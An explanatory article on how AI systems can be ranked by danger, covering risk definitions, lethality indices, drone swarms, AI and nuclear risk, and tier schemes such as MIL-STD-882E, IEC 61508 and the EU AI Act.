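# Ranking AI technologies by danger, and whether combined systems are more dangerous than single ones

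## What is being ranked and what is being claimed

Ranking AI technologies by danger means sorting artificial intelligence (AI) systems into ordered levels according to the harm they could do. These systems include chatbots that draft letters, software that balances a power grid, and fleets of driverless cars. A ranking can take into account physical capability, lethality and systemic reach. *Physical capability* is a system's power to change the material world through its own machinery or through equipment it controls. *Lethality* is how many people the system could kill, and how readily, if it failed or someone misused it. *Systemic reach* is how much of society depends on the system and would suffer if it failed.

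The ranking often comes with a second claim, that connected AI systems are more dangerous together than their separate places in the ranking suggest. People often put this as "the risks multiply". *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, gives a version of this claim, that linked systems may produce unstable or dangerous outcomes even though each one seems to behave as intended in isolation. If that is right, inspectors could put every AI system in a town on the correct level and still misjudge the danger to the town.

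### Hazard, probability and severity

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk, though in ordinary speech both words mean much the same as danger. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft international safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be.

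In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use the ocean to illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in a liner is a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. Similarly, software that can switch off a city's power is a hazard wherever an operator installs it, but the risk depends on safeguards, such as a limit on how many lines it may switch at once or an engineer who can overrule it. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard too, because a hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it. From this they argue that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, someone put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. The man would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have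 called it very risky.

According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm includes exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, a faulty grid command is a hazardous event, but it harms no one if a relay blocks it.

Severity needs a scale, such as money, deaths or hours without water, and the choice of scale matters. In its risk lexicon, the British product-safety regulator OPSS points to European guidelines with four severity categories. These range from injuries treatable with first aid to death, and depend partly on whether the victim can recover. Such categories rank harms but do not measure how much worse one is than another. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems as organisations deploy them, therefore does not convert such categories into numbers and average them. It calculates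 an average loss only where severity has a true unit.

For Kaplan and Garrick, a full description of a risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. They define a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. A ranking of AI systems by the worst they could do is therefore mostly a ranking of hazards, and a well-guarded system near the top may carry less risk than a poorly guarded one further down.

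### Expected loss and the probability of a catastrophe

There are two common ways to squeeze such a list into one number. The first is *expected loss*: multiply each possible loss by its probability, then add up the results. In symbols, with probabilities *p* and losses *x*,

expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Expected loss is the average loss over a very long run of identical years. The probability of a catastrophe is the chance that the loss reaches a stated threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI failures could grow to civilisational scale, warn that the probability of a defined catastrophe "is not interchangeable with expected loss".

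Two imaginary systems show why. One handles a city's parking payments and fails often, but each failure does little harm. The other operates a dam's gates and almost never fails.

| System | Yearly chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss per year | Yearly chance of losing $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking payments | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 | 0 |
| Dam gates | 0.01% | $2 billion | $200,000 | 0.01% |

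The parking system has the higher expected loss, but the dam is more likely to cause a billion-dollar disaster. Both rankings are calculated correctly. If the threshold for a disaster is lowered from $1 billion to $500,000, the parking system ranks as more dangerous by both measures, so a probability of catastrophe means little without a definition of catastrophe.

Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because this treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. They prefer "probability and consequence", and they draw risk as a curve that shows, for each size of damage, the chance of damage at least that large. The area under the curve is the expected loss, and the curve's height at the level of damage chosen as the threshold for a catastrophe is the probability of a catastrophe.

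Expected loss can make a catastrophe look serious even when its probability is tiny. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined physicists' upper bounds on the chance that a collider experiment would destroy the Earth. The bounds were low enough to ignore in most settings, but they no longer looked negligible when converted into expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to eight expected deaths. Kent also argued that even an expected toll below one death would not show the risk to be negligible, because reasonable people are averse to risk and would want a wider margin where the whole world is at stake.

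How much extra weight a disaster deserves is a value judgment that no formula can settle. Srivastava handles it with rules that base testing and monitoring effort on consequences, not frequency alone. Severe or irreversible consequences bring stricter rules, and having a safeguard does not lower their classification.

### Risk tiers and critical infrastructure

A *risk tier* is a level in an ordered scheme for classifying systems, with duties or safeguards attached to it. Tiers help decide where those duties should apply, because inspectors, testing time and political support are limited, and strict rules cost money even when they fall on harmless products. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing booklet for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, argues for tiers on the grounds that some AI systems will matter more than others and that attention should go to those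 that could create outsized risk. The think tank's longer report calls for risk-tiered approval, independent review and audit logs in high-risk uses such as military decision support and biological design. Existing schemes, including the European Union's AI Act and AI companies' safety policies, differ in how they assign the levels.

When the United States tried to list its *critical infrastructure*, it had no working threshold for what to include. The term covers services such as power, water, transport, communications and finance. A 2001 statute defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The federal government divides it into 16 sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Department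 of Homeland Security's database of such assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants and dams.

Congress then required a separate, prioritised list. After 2009, officials judged nominations by four kinds of consequence: deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, with 88 in Level 1 and the rest in the less critical Level 2. This reduced the number of things to worry about, but it is less clear whether it helped anyone. Federal auditors reported in 2022 that people who worked with the results found them of little use.

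The early database also counted assets inconsistently, a flaw that matters for AI. San Francisco entered its entire light-rail system as a single asset, while New York City entered subway stations one by one. Every ranking needs a unit, and the choice of unit determines whether anyone will look at the connections between the parts. The law's definition has a similar flaw. The Congressional Research Service observes that an attack on a system outside the definition can still present systemic risk, because such systems are interconnected.

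### Three AI systems in one town

An imaginary town has three AI systems. One controls the electricity grid, one runs the water supply pumps, and one drives a fleet of taxis. Each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, which would cost $10 million. The figures are deliberately round and describe each system measured alone.

The expected loss from each system is 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a year, so all three tie in a ranking by expected loss. They probably would not tie in a ranking by lethality or by systemic reach. A taxi can kill a pedestrian directly, whereas a grid failure may kill nobody at first but still affect every household.

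Now suppose the systems form a *combination*, which means that they exchange signals, depend on one another, share a component or can be used together. The town offers a case of each:

- The grid controller sends electricity prices to the pumping controller, which moves its pumping to the cheap hours.
- The pumps stop when the power does.
- All three systems rely on the same forecasting model from the same supplier.
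- An attacker who gained access to the taxis and the grid could block the roads during a blackout.

The figures of 1% and $10 million don't show any of these links, so an official who knows only those figures is in much the same position as the man with the mailbox.

### The combination claim in five premises

"The risks multiply" packs several statements into three words. Spelled out, the argument runs:

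1. AI systems increasingly connect to one another or share parts.
2. These connections and shared parts change the probability or the size of harm.
3. The change is upward.
4. The combined risk is more than additive: it exceeds the sum of the risks of the separate systems, each measured alone.
5. Rankings of single systems therefore understate the danger.

A reader may accept some of these premises and reject others, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

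Premise 1, on growing connection, concerns what organisations have installed, so the relevant evidence includes purchasing records, surveys of operators and suppliers' market shares. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes AI entering critical infrastructure across many sectors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) highlights cases where many services adopt one central model, a "monoculture". These descriptions identify a pattern, but measuring how common it is would require an inventory, for example of how many water utilities run the same model as the neighbouring power grid.

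The clearest evidence for premise 2, that connections change the harm, is an experiment that runs the same systems separately and then together with everything else held fixed. Accident investigations also help. Looking only for malfunctions would not be enough, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces systemic risks to interactions among systems that may all be working as designed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the related point that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole. It relies largely on constructed scenarios, including one about an AI-run electricity grid, and describes research on the subject as only beginning. Such scenarios can show that a route to harm is conceivable, but not how often it would lead to harm.

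Connecting systems can reduce danger as well as increase it, although premise 3 claims only the increase. For example, a grid controller that warns the pumping controller of a coming outage gives it time to fill the water tanks. Sienicki and Sienicki recognize that some interactions reinforce a disruption, while others let institutions absorb or contain it. Evidence on premise 3 therefore has to include the failures that a connection prevented, which are hard to find in accident files.

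Premise 4 requires numbers for the risk of each system alone and the risk of the combination, in the same unit and over the same period. It also requires a named measure, because the answer for expected loss can differ from the answer for the probability of a catastrophe. For instance, a shared defect can make a year in which all three of the town's systems fail much more likely without changing the average yearly loss. In that case, someone can accept premise 3 for the catastrophe and reject premise 4 for expected loss. Premise 4 also doesn't require multiplication. "More than additive" covers any excess over the sum, whereas a *multiplicative* risk is a product of stated factors. The Federation of American Scientists multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, but these are factors within one risk, not the risks of separate systems, and it presents the formula as a rule of thumb rather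 than a literal equation.

Premise 5 is about the rankings themselves, so the evidence is in the rules of tier schemes and how assessors apply them. If assessors already take the pumping controller's power supply and shared forecasting model into account when they test it, their ranking may not understate the risk, even if the first four premises hold. Wide tiers can have a similar effect, because a combination may carry more risk than the sum of its parts and still belong in the same tier as its most dangerous member.

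## Physical capability, lethality and systemic reach

An assessor can assign an AI system to a tier by measuring its physical capability, lethality or systemic reach. These measures are easy to confuse because the most alarming systems, such as the controller of a chemical plant, score high on all three. Other systems score high on one and low on another. A driverless forklift can lift a tonne, but few people would notice if it stopped. A card-payment network only moves data, yet its failure could prevent shoppers across a whole country from paying by card.

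### Physical capability

Some systems change the material world through their own machinery, as a forklift does with its motors. Others control equipment over a network, as a grid controller does when it opens and closes a utility's switches. A chatbot that drafts letters neither has nor controls such equipment, so it changes nothing material until a person acts on what it writes.

Engineers can measure the physical capability of machinery and networked equipment in units such as force, speed and energy, and can list the devices the software has permission to command. An assessor learns more from that list than from the software's name, since the same language model could draft letters for one company and open valves for another.

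Effects that pass through people are harder to measure. Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, propose counting the human steps between a system's output and the harm. They call a system "physical" if it runs hardware that acts on its surroundings, and "virtual" if it does not. In their view a virtual system is directly responsible for a harm when the number of steps falls below a threshold, and the threshold rises in proportion to the severity of the harm. With *n* steps, severity *s* and a constant *k*, the condition is

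*n* < *k* × *s*.

A long chain of steps can therefore clear a system of responsibility for a minor injury but not for many deaths. Summers and Coronado give no value for *k* and only four ordered levels for *s*: harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many.

Summers and Coronado count as a step only a decision by someone or something outside the system that depends on what came before and is necessary for what follows. Tasks that people could do in any order count as one step. In their main example, an experiment, a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery algorithm to look for toxic compounds, and it produced 40,000 candidates in six hours. They count two steps between that list and any deaths, because someone would have to make a substance and then deploy it. Finding a laboratory and hiring chemists are both part of making it. They count only one step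 in the case of Molly Russell, a girl who took her own life in 2017 after social media algorithms had filled her feeds with material that romanticised self-harm. They argue that her distress was not a separate step, because she did not choose it.

The count ignores how hard each step is. A skilled team might fail to make a chemical weapon, while clicking on a link takes a second, yet each counts as one step. The threshold also makes what looks like a measure of physical capability depend partly on lethality, since a deadlier outcome allows a longer chain. This isn't a flaw for Summers and Coronado's purpose, because they designed the threshold to assign responsibility, on the model of liability law. For ranking physical capability, the number of steps without the threshold is more useful, together with some estimate of how hard each step is.

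Software can do physical damage without a person's help if it controls machinery. People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes object that software has no body, and Summers and Coronado accept that an algorithm cannot itself perform a physical action. But Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites Stuxnet, malware that reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. People wrote and released Stuxnet, probably without any modern AI, but it acted through the plant's own equipment, and nobody there had to decide to break a centrifuge.

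The objection is stronger against a system that can only talk, because at each step that needs a human, someone may refuse, make a mistake or get caught. But the number of human steps can change while the software stays the same. Summers and Coronado point out that an automated synthesis machine could replace the chemist, and that an AI system can itself recruit a human helper.

### Lethality

In *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a Historical Evaluation and Research Organization study for the US Army, the military historian Trevor Dupuy scored the lethality of weapons from the sword to the hydrogen bomb. He took lethality to mean a weapon's inherent capability to kill people or disable equipment in a given period. Writers often credit Dupuy with that wording, but *Trevor Dupuy’s Definitions of Lethality* (Woodford, 2019) attributes it to the study's army sponsor.

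Dupuy's index for a simple weapon is a product of six factors:

- **Rate of fire:** the number of effective strikes in an hour under ideal conditions, ignoring the supply of ammunition.
- **Targets per strike:** the number of people one strike could disable if they stood packed together, with four square feet each.
- **Relative effect:** the likelihood that a hit disables its target.
- **Range factor:** 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards.
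- **Accuracy:** the chance that an aimed strike hits.
- **Reliability:** an allowance for misfires and duds.

For a sword, Dupuy assumed 100 blows an hour, of which one in five disables an opponent, and set the other factors at 1. The index is therefore 100 × 0.2, or 20. For a First World War machine gun with a range of 600 yards, it is 16,000 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.775 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 12,700. A one-megaton nuclear explosion scores 661,500,000, counting only the area of the blast and not heat or radiation. For a tank or an aircraft, Dupuy multiplied the total score of the weapons on board by the square root of the vehicle's speed in miles per hour, then added an allowance for its ability to survive a hit.

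These scores are theoretical and can differ widely from the casualties weapons cause in battle. Dupuy chose the constant in the range factor "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". He scored the mid-19th-century rifle at 154 and the older flintlock musket at 47, so the rifle's score is more than three times as high. But when he compared eight Napoleonic battles with eight from the American Civil War, the rifle had caused only 1.84 times as many casualties per weapon. That figure is itself rough, because he had to assume what share of the wounds each kind of weapon had inflicted. He attributed the smaller difference to armies fighting from further away when they faced rifles.

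The same thing happened over centuries. Average casualty rates in land battles have fallen since the 17th century although weapons have become far deadlier, according to the Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016). Armies spread out, and the area that 100,000 soldiers occupy grew 4,000-fold between antiquity and the late 20th century. Dupuy therefore added a correction for dispersion. Some analysts now include the opponent in the definition of lethality. RUSI's *Measuring Lethality*, a 2026 paper from a London defence think tank, defines it as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the casualties it suffers.

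An assessor could use Dupuy's method to score armed AI systems, but the method has no factor for how easily someone could obtain or misuse a system. A chatbot would also score zero, because it has no rate of fire.

### Drone swarms and nuclear weapons

Software that lets one person launch thousands of weapons could make those weapons much more lethal, if lethality depends partly on how many strikes can be delivered. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, argues that some drone swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He defines a swarm as drones that communicate and adjust to one another without human direction, and his claim covers only armed swarms that both move and choose targets by themselves.

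Official definitions could not settle the matter, since an earlier study had found 20 definitions of weapons of mass destruction in use within the US government alone. Kallenborn instead asked why people set such weapons apart, and compared swarms with them on three grounds:

- **Scale of harm:** a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties, because its owner can keep adding drones.
- **Morality:** an autonomous swarm cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, so it would kill indiscriminately, as poison gas does.
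- **Method of killing:** here the likeness fails, because a swarm's bullets and explosives work like any others.

He also expects swarms to be less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons.

The argument from scale is too broad on its own, because an army could also keep adding cannon, and Kallenborn himself rejects a definition that would include everything from handguns to tanks. Swarms differ from cannon in that they don't need a crew for each weapon. Kallenborn notes that a human operator for every attack drone would be infeasible in a swarm of tens of thousands, so autonomy removes a limit that has always applied to other weapons.

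The moral argument depends on the state of the technology. Kallenborn cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 thought that machines might achieve limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years, and Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could eventually do better than soldiers. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian weapon designs can already find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December 2026. A weapon that can choose a target cannot necessarily choose a lawful one, so the central question in Kallenborn's moral argument remains open.

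In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) thought autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe on their own in the near term, partly because of cost and limited supply. Their threshold for a global catastrophe was one million deaths, within anything from minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. Even on an estimate that put small lethal drones at $100 each, swarms looked somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. A 2019 forecast also put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade.

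The war in Ukraine has made the supply argument out of date. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026 alone. Not all of these drones are autonomous weapons, and their average price of roughly €3,300 is far above $100, so the argument from cost looks stronger than it did. Maas and colleagues' other doubts still apply too. Someone would have to deliver the swarms across several regions, and several states already own weapons at least as destructive.

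Maas and colleagues see a much greater potential for global catastrophe where AI meets nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which it could make nuclear war more likely:

- AI could make launch or targeting decisions itself, although few states seem interested in that.
- It could speed up a crisis until leaders have too little time to think.
- It could fail in a supporting system, such as the electricity supply of a command centre.
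- It could distort the information on which leaders rely.
- It could help attackers break into command systems.
- It could help one side track the other's nuclear-armed submarines, which might make a first strike look winnable.

The potential death toll is far higher than for drones. By one estimate, the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries. An AI system that only reads radar data could therefore contribute to more deaths than any armed drone. But the six routes are hypothetical scenarios without probabilities, so they are better evidence of how large the danger is than of how likely it is.

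### Systemic reach

Systemic reach depends on how many people rely on a system, how easily they can switch to something else and how long the service takes to recover. A rough measure multiplies the three:

person-hours without service = people served × share without a substitute × hours until recovery.

Suppose the grid in the imaginary town serves 50,000 people, a tenth of them have generators, and a failure lasts ten hours. The town loses 50,000 × 0.9 × 10, or 450,000 person-hours of electricity. The taxi fleet has 5,000 regular passengers, four fifths of whom can take the bus, and it needs 48 hours to recover. Its passengers lose 5,000 × 0.2 × 48, or 48,000 person-hours of transport. On these figures, the grid has more than nine times the reach of the taxis, even though the taxis are out of service for longer.

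The measure is crude. It treats a thousand people without water for an hour the same as one person without water for six weeks, although only the second case would be fatal. It also counts only direct users, so it leaves out residents with generators, even though they too lose water when the pumps lose power.

Chin's scheme helps to describe what such a count leaves out. It characterises AI risks along seven dimensions. Four concern the source of the harm: *intent* separates misuse from accident, *competency* separates harm from a system's abilities and harm from its failures, *entity* records whether people or AI systems act, and *polarity* whether one agent is involved or several. The other three bear more directly on systemic reach:

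- **Linearity:** a linear risk runs from cause to harm along a simple chain. A non-linear one involves feedback or cascades, so a small disturbance can have disproportionate effects.
- **Reach:** consequences are internalised if they stay mostly with those involved in the activity, and externalised if they spill over to third parties.
- **Order:** a first-order effect comes directly from the system, while a second-order effect is a consequence of an earlier one. If AI caused mass unemployment, the political unrest that followed would be second-order.

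Chin's "reach" separates internalised from externalised risks and doesn't count the people affected, so it differs from systemic reach. Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as internalised, despite the prospect of mass deaths, and the environmental harm from data centres as externalised. The first label is odd, because most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in releasing it. Chin's other dimensions of linearity and order are more helpful to an assessor. The person-hours formula works best for linear, first-order harm, such as the loss of lighting in a blackout. If the blackout also cuts off the water supply, that is a second-order effect, which the assessor has to trace separately. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, so the dimensions describe risks without ranking them.

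### Autonomy, speed and reversibility

Three other properties often appear in discussions of dangerous AI, and none can stand in for the criteria above.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human decisions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of cargo drones that fly themselves along routes calculated by software, with an operator taking manual control only in the final minutes. By contrast, the machine gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 had a human operator more than 1,000 miles away, and Maas and colleagues report that AI only helped correct for the signal delay. Autonomy matters more in combination with other properties. In Kallenborn's example, a gun turret that picks its own targets poses little threat on the Antarctic sea ice, but with wheels it could reach a research station.

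Speed is how quickly harm follows from an error or an attack. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the US stock market before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash was fast and far-reaching, but it killed nobody. Speed raises risk mainly by leaving people no time to step in.

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm. It differs from recovery time, because a utility may restore power within a day, but no one can revive a patient who died in the blackout. Summers and Coronado rank a single death above injuries to many people for this reason. They acknowledge that others would rank widespread injuries higher, since these may do more harm in total.

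### Five hard cases

An automated insulin pump delivers a hormone straight into the body, and an overdose can kill the wearer without any further human decision. A ranking by mechanical force would put the pump near the bottom because its motor is tiny, but its physical capability also depends on what it touches. Its systemic reach is small, since at most one person depends on each pump and that person can usually switch to injections.

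A warehouse robot is strong enough to crush a worker. If it stops, orders arrive late, but another robot or warehouse can often take over.

A chatbot that can advise on pathogens has no machinery. Under the step-counting rule, its advice is at least two human steps away from any deaths, because someone has to produce the pathogen and release it. The worst outcome is a pandemic. When Chin reviewed the evidence in 2025, studies disagreed about how much a chatbot would add to that danger. One found no support for a significant increase in risk, while another found that recent models could give motivated people significant guidance. Many people may rely on the same chatbot for harmless work, but they can switch to a rival.

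An armed drone can easily kill people with its own weapons. Few people depend on any particular drone, and a military unit that loses one can launch another.

The last case is automation that configures a cloud network, the equipment linking the data centres from which businesses rent computing. It can change only that equipment's settings, so any deaths it caused would be indirect. But one wrong setting could cut off thousands of organisations at once, including hospitals, and might also lock out the engineers trying to fix the problem.

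The table ranks the five from 1 (most dangerous) to 5, with lethality judged by the worst single event. The ranks are rough judgments, and a reader may want to swap some of them.

| System | Physical capability | Lethality | Systemic reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chatbot able to advise on pathogens | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Armed drone | 1 | 2 | 5 |
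| Cloud network automation | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each column of the table ranks the systems differently, and each ranking depends on the assessor's choices. If the assessor judged lethality by how readily each system kills, the drone would come first and the chatbot would be last or close to it. The choice of unit also matters, because the table compares one pump, one robot and one drone with an entire chatbot service and an entire cloud network. A swarm of drones, or all the pumps that run the same software, would rank higher on lethality than a single drone or pump.

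One way to produce a single list is to add up each system's ranks on the three criteria, with the lowest total being the most dangerous. The chatbot, the drone and the cloud automation tie at 8, ahead of the robot at 9 and the pump at 12. Counting physical capability twice puts the drone first, while doubling lethality favors the chatbot and doubling systemic reach favors the cloud automation. Real tier schemes use other rules to merge criteria, but producing a single ranking always requires deciding how much each criterion matters.

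## How tier schemes assign a system to a level

Published tier schemes assign levels by different methods, and rarely by adding up ranks. Engineers look a system up in a table, lawyers match its use against a list, AI companies test it for particular abilities, and some newer schemes have an assessor fill in a scoresheet. The grid controller in the imaginary town, which has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million failure, reaches the top level under some of these methods and gets no level under others.

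### Severity crossed with control

The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sorts hazards into four categories by the worst accident each could cause. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version as current.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
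| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Meeting either criterion is enough, and environmental damage can also decide the category. The town's controller is rated Catastrophic because its failure costs exactly $10 million.

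For most hazards, the assessor then picks a probability level and reads the risk off a matrix as High, Serious, Medium or Low. A 1% yearly chance of failure comes to about 22% over 25 years. An assessor who judges that to be "unlikely, but possible" rates the risk Serious, while one who judges failure likely to happen at some point rates it High.

The standard does not accept this method alone for software. Most programs are specific to one application, so engineers have no failure history from which to estimate a probability. Assessors instead combine severity with the degree of control the software has over hazardous equipment. This gives a criticality index from 1, which requires the most checking, to 5, which requires none. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this approach as unique to the standard.

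| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls the equipment, and nothing can reliably step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or tells an operator to act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs someone or something else to complete each command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
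| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same grid controller software could get an index of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much control it has and what safeguards are in place. If it switches power lines by itself and nothing can stop a bad command, it falls into category 1 and gets an index of 1. Adding a relay that blocks bad commands in time moves it to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because the possible accident is still catastrophic. If an engineer must complete every command and there are independent backups, the index becomes 2. If the software only offers background advice, the index is 3.

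At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests. Developers who skip the work required at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme's manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The standard says that the index does not assess risk. Software with an index of 1 may be very reliable, but its developers must produce more evidence of that.

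A single death is enough for the highest severity category, Catastrophic, so an insulin pump that could kill its wearer and a weapon that could kill thousands fall in the same category. Military organisations can adapt the scheme. The US Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules for a test complex, treats the standard's Serious software risk as High.

Connecting software to other systems can change its control category. Under the standard, engineers who build older software into a "system of systems" should evaluate its category again and check whether it could contribute to accidents in the larger system. In the town, engineers would reassess the grid controller once it starts sending prices to the pumps.

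### Failure targets for safety functions

Civilian industry often relies on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, explains that its safety integrity levels (SILs) belong to safety functions. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The level depends on how much the function must reduce the risk:

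| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the town will tolerate one serious grid failure in 50,000 years. The AI controller alone would cause one every 100 years, so the town needs a 500-fold reduction. A protective relay could provide this if it failed no more than once in every 500 times it was needed, which is SIL 2. This level applies to the relay's protective function, and the controller has no level. The calculation assumes that the relay doesn't fail for the same reason as the controller. O'Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, stresses that the safety system must be separate from and independent of the ordinary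 control system.

Functions that run continuously have hourly targets instead. SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, while SIL 4 allows between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The controller's failure rate of 1% a year is about 1.1 failures per million hours. If the town relied on the controller itself to keep the grid safe, that rate would meet only SIL 1, the lowest level.

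O'Sullivan also shows a chart that engineers use to choose a level based on how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, how likely the event is and how bad the consequences would be. The consequences range from minor injury to many deaths, so engineers can distinguish a single death from a disaster, which they cannot do with *MIL-STD-882E*.

Failure targets are difficult to apply to software that has learned its behaviour from data, because engineers cannot check it line by line against a specification. A draft third edition of the standard deals with this partly by limiting which AI software it covers. Broadly, existing safety methods are enough for class I software, class II needs additional ones, and no known set of methods is enough for class III. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page by the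 British standards body BSI, the draft applies to class I, and to class II if developers also meet the requirements of a separate technical specification. It does not apply to class III algorithms, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs them. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists voting on the new edition as closed on 13 November 2026 and the edition as still in development.

### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

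The European Union's AI Act classifies AI largely by what people use it for. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) identifies three levels of risk in the Act. The Act prohibits unacceptable-risk systems, imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems to voluntary codes. Many guides add a "limited-risk" level for systems such as chatbots, which must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but the paper does not count this as a separate level.

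The bans in the prohibited level protect people's rights and dignity, so the level is not a list of the deadliest systems. It includes software that infers employees' emotions at work, for example. Since 2 December 2026 it has also covered AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The bans also depend on a system's purpose, and the Act permits emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act weighs possible harm against the reason for using a system.

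A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by being part of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. An AI-controlled insulin pump would normally qualify this way. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The critical-infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

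It is hard to say whether the town's grid controller is a safety component. The Act's 2024 text defines one as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A controller that could black out a hospital seems to fit. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, a controller that balances the town's electricity might fall outside the entry because the grid cannot run without it, while a small fault monitor beside it would be high-risk. The recital also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

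Even a system on the list can escape the high-risk level if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk. The 2024 text allows this when the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

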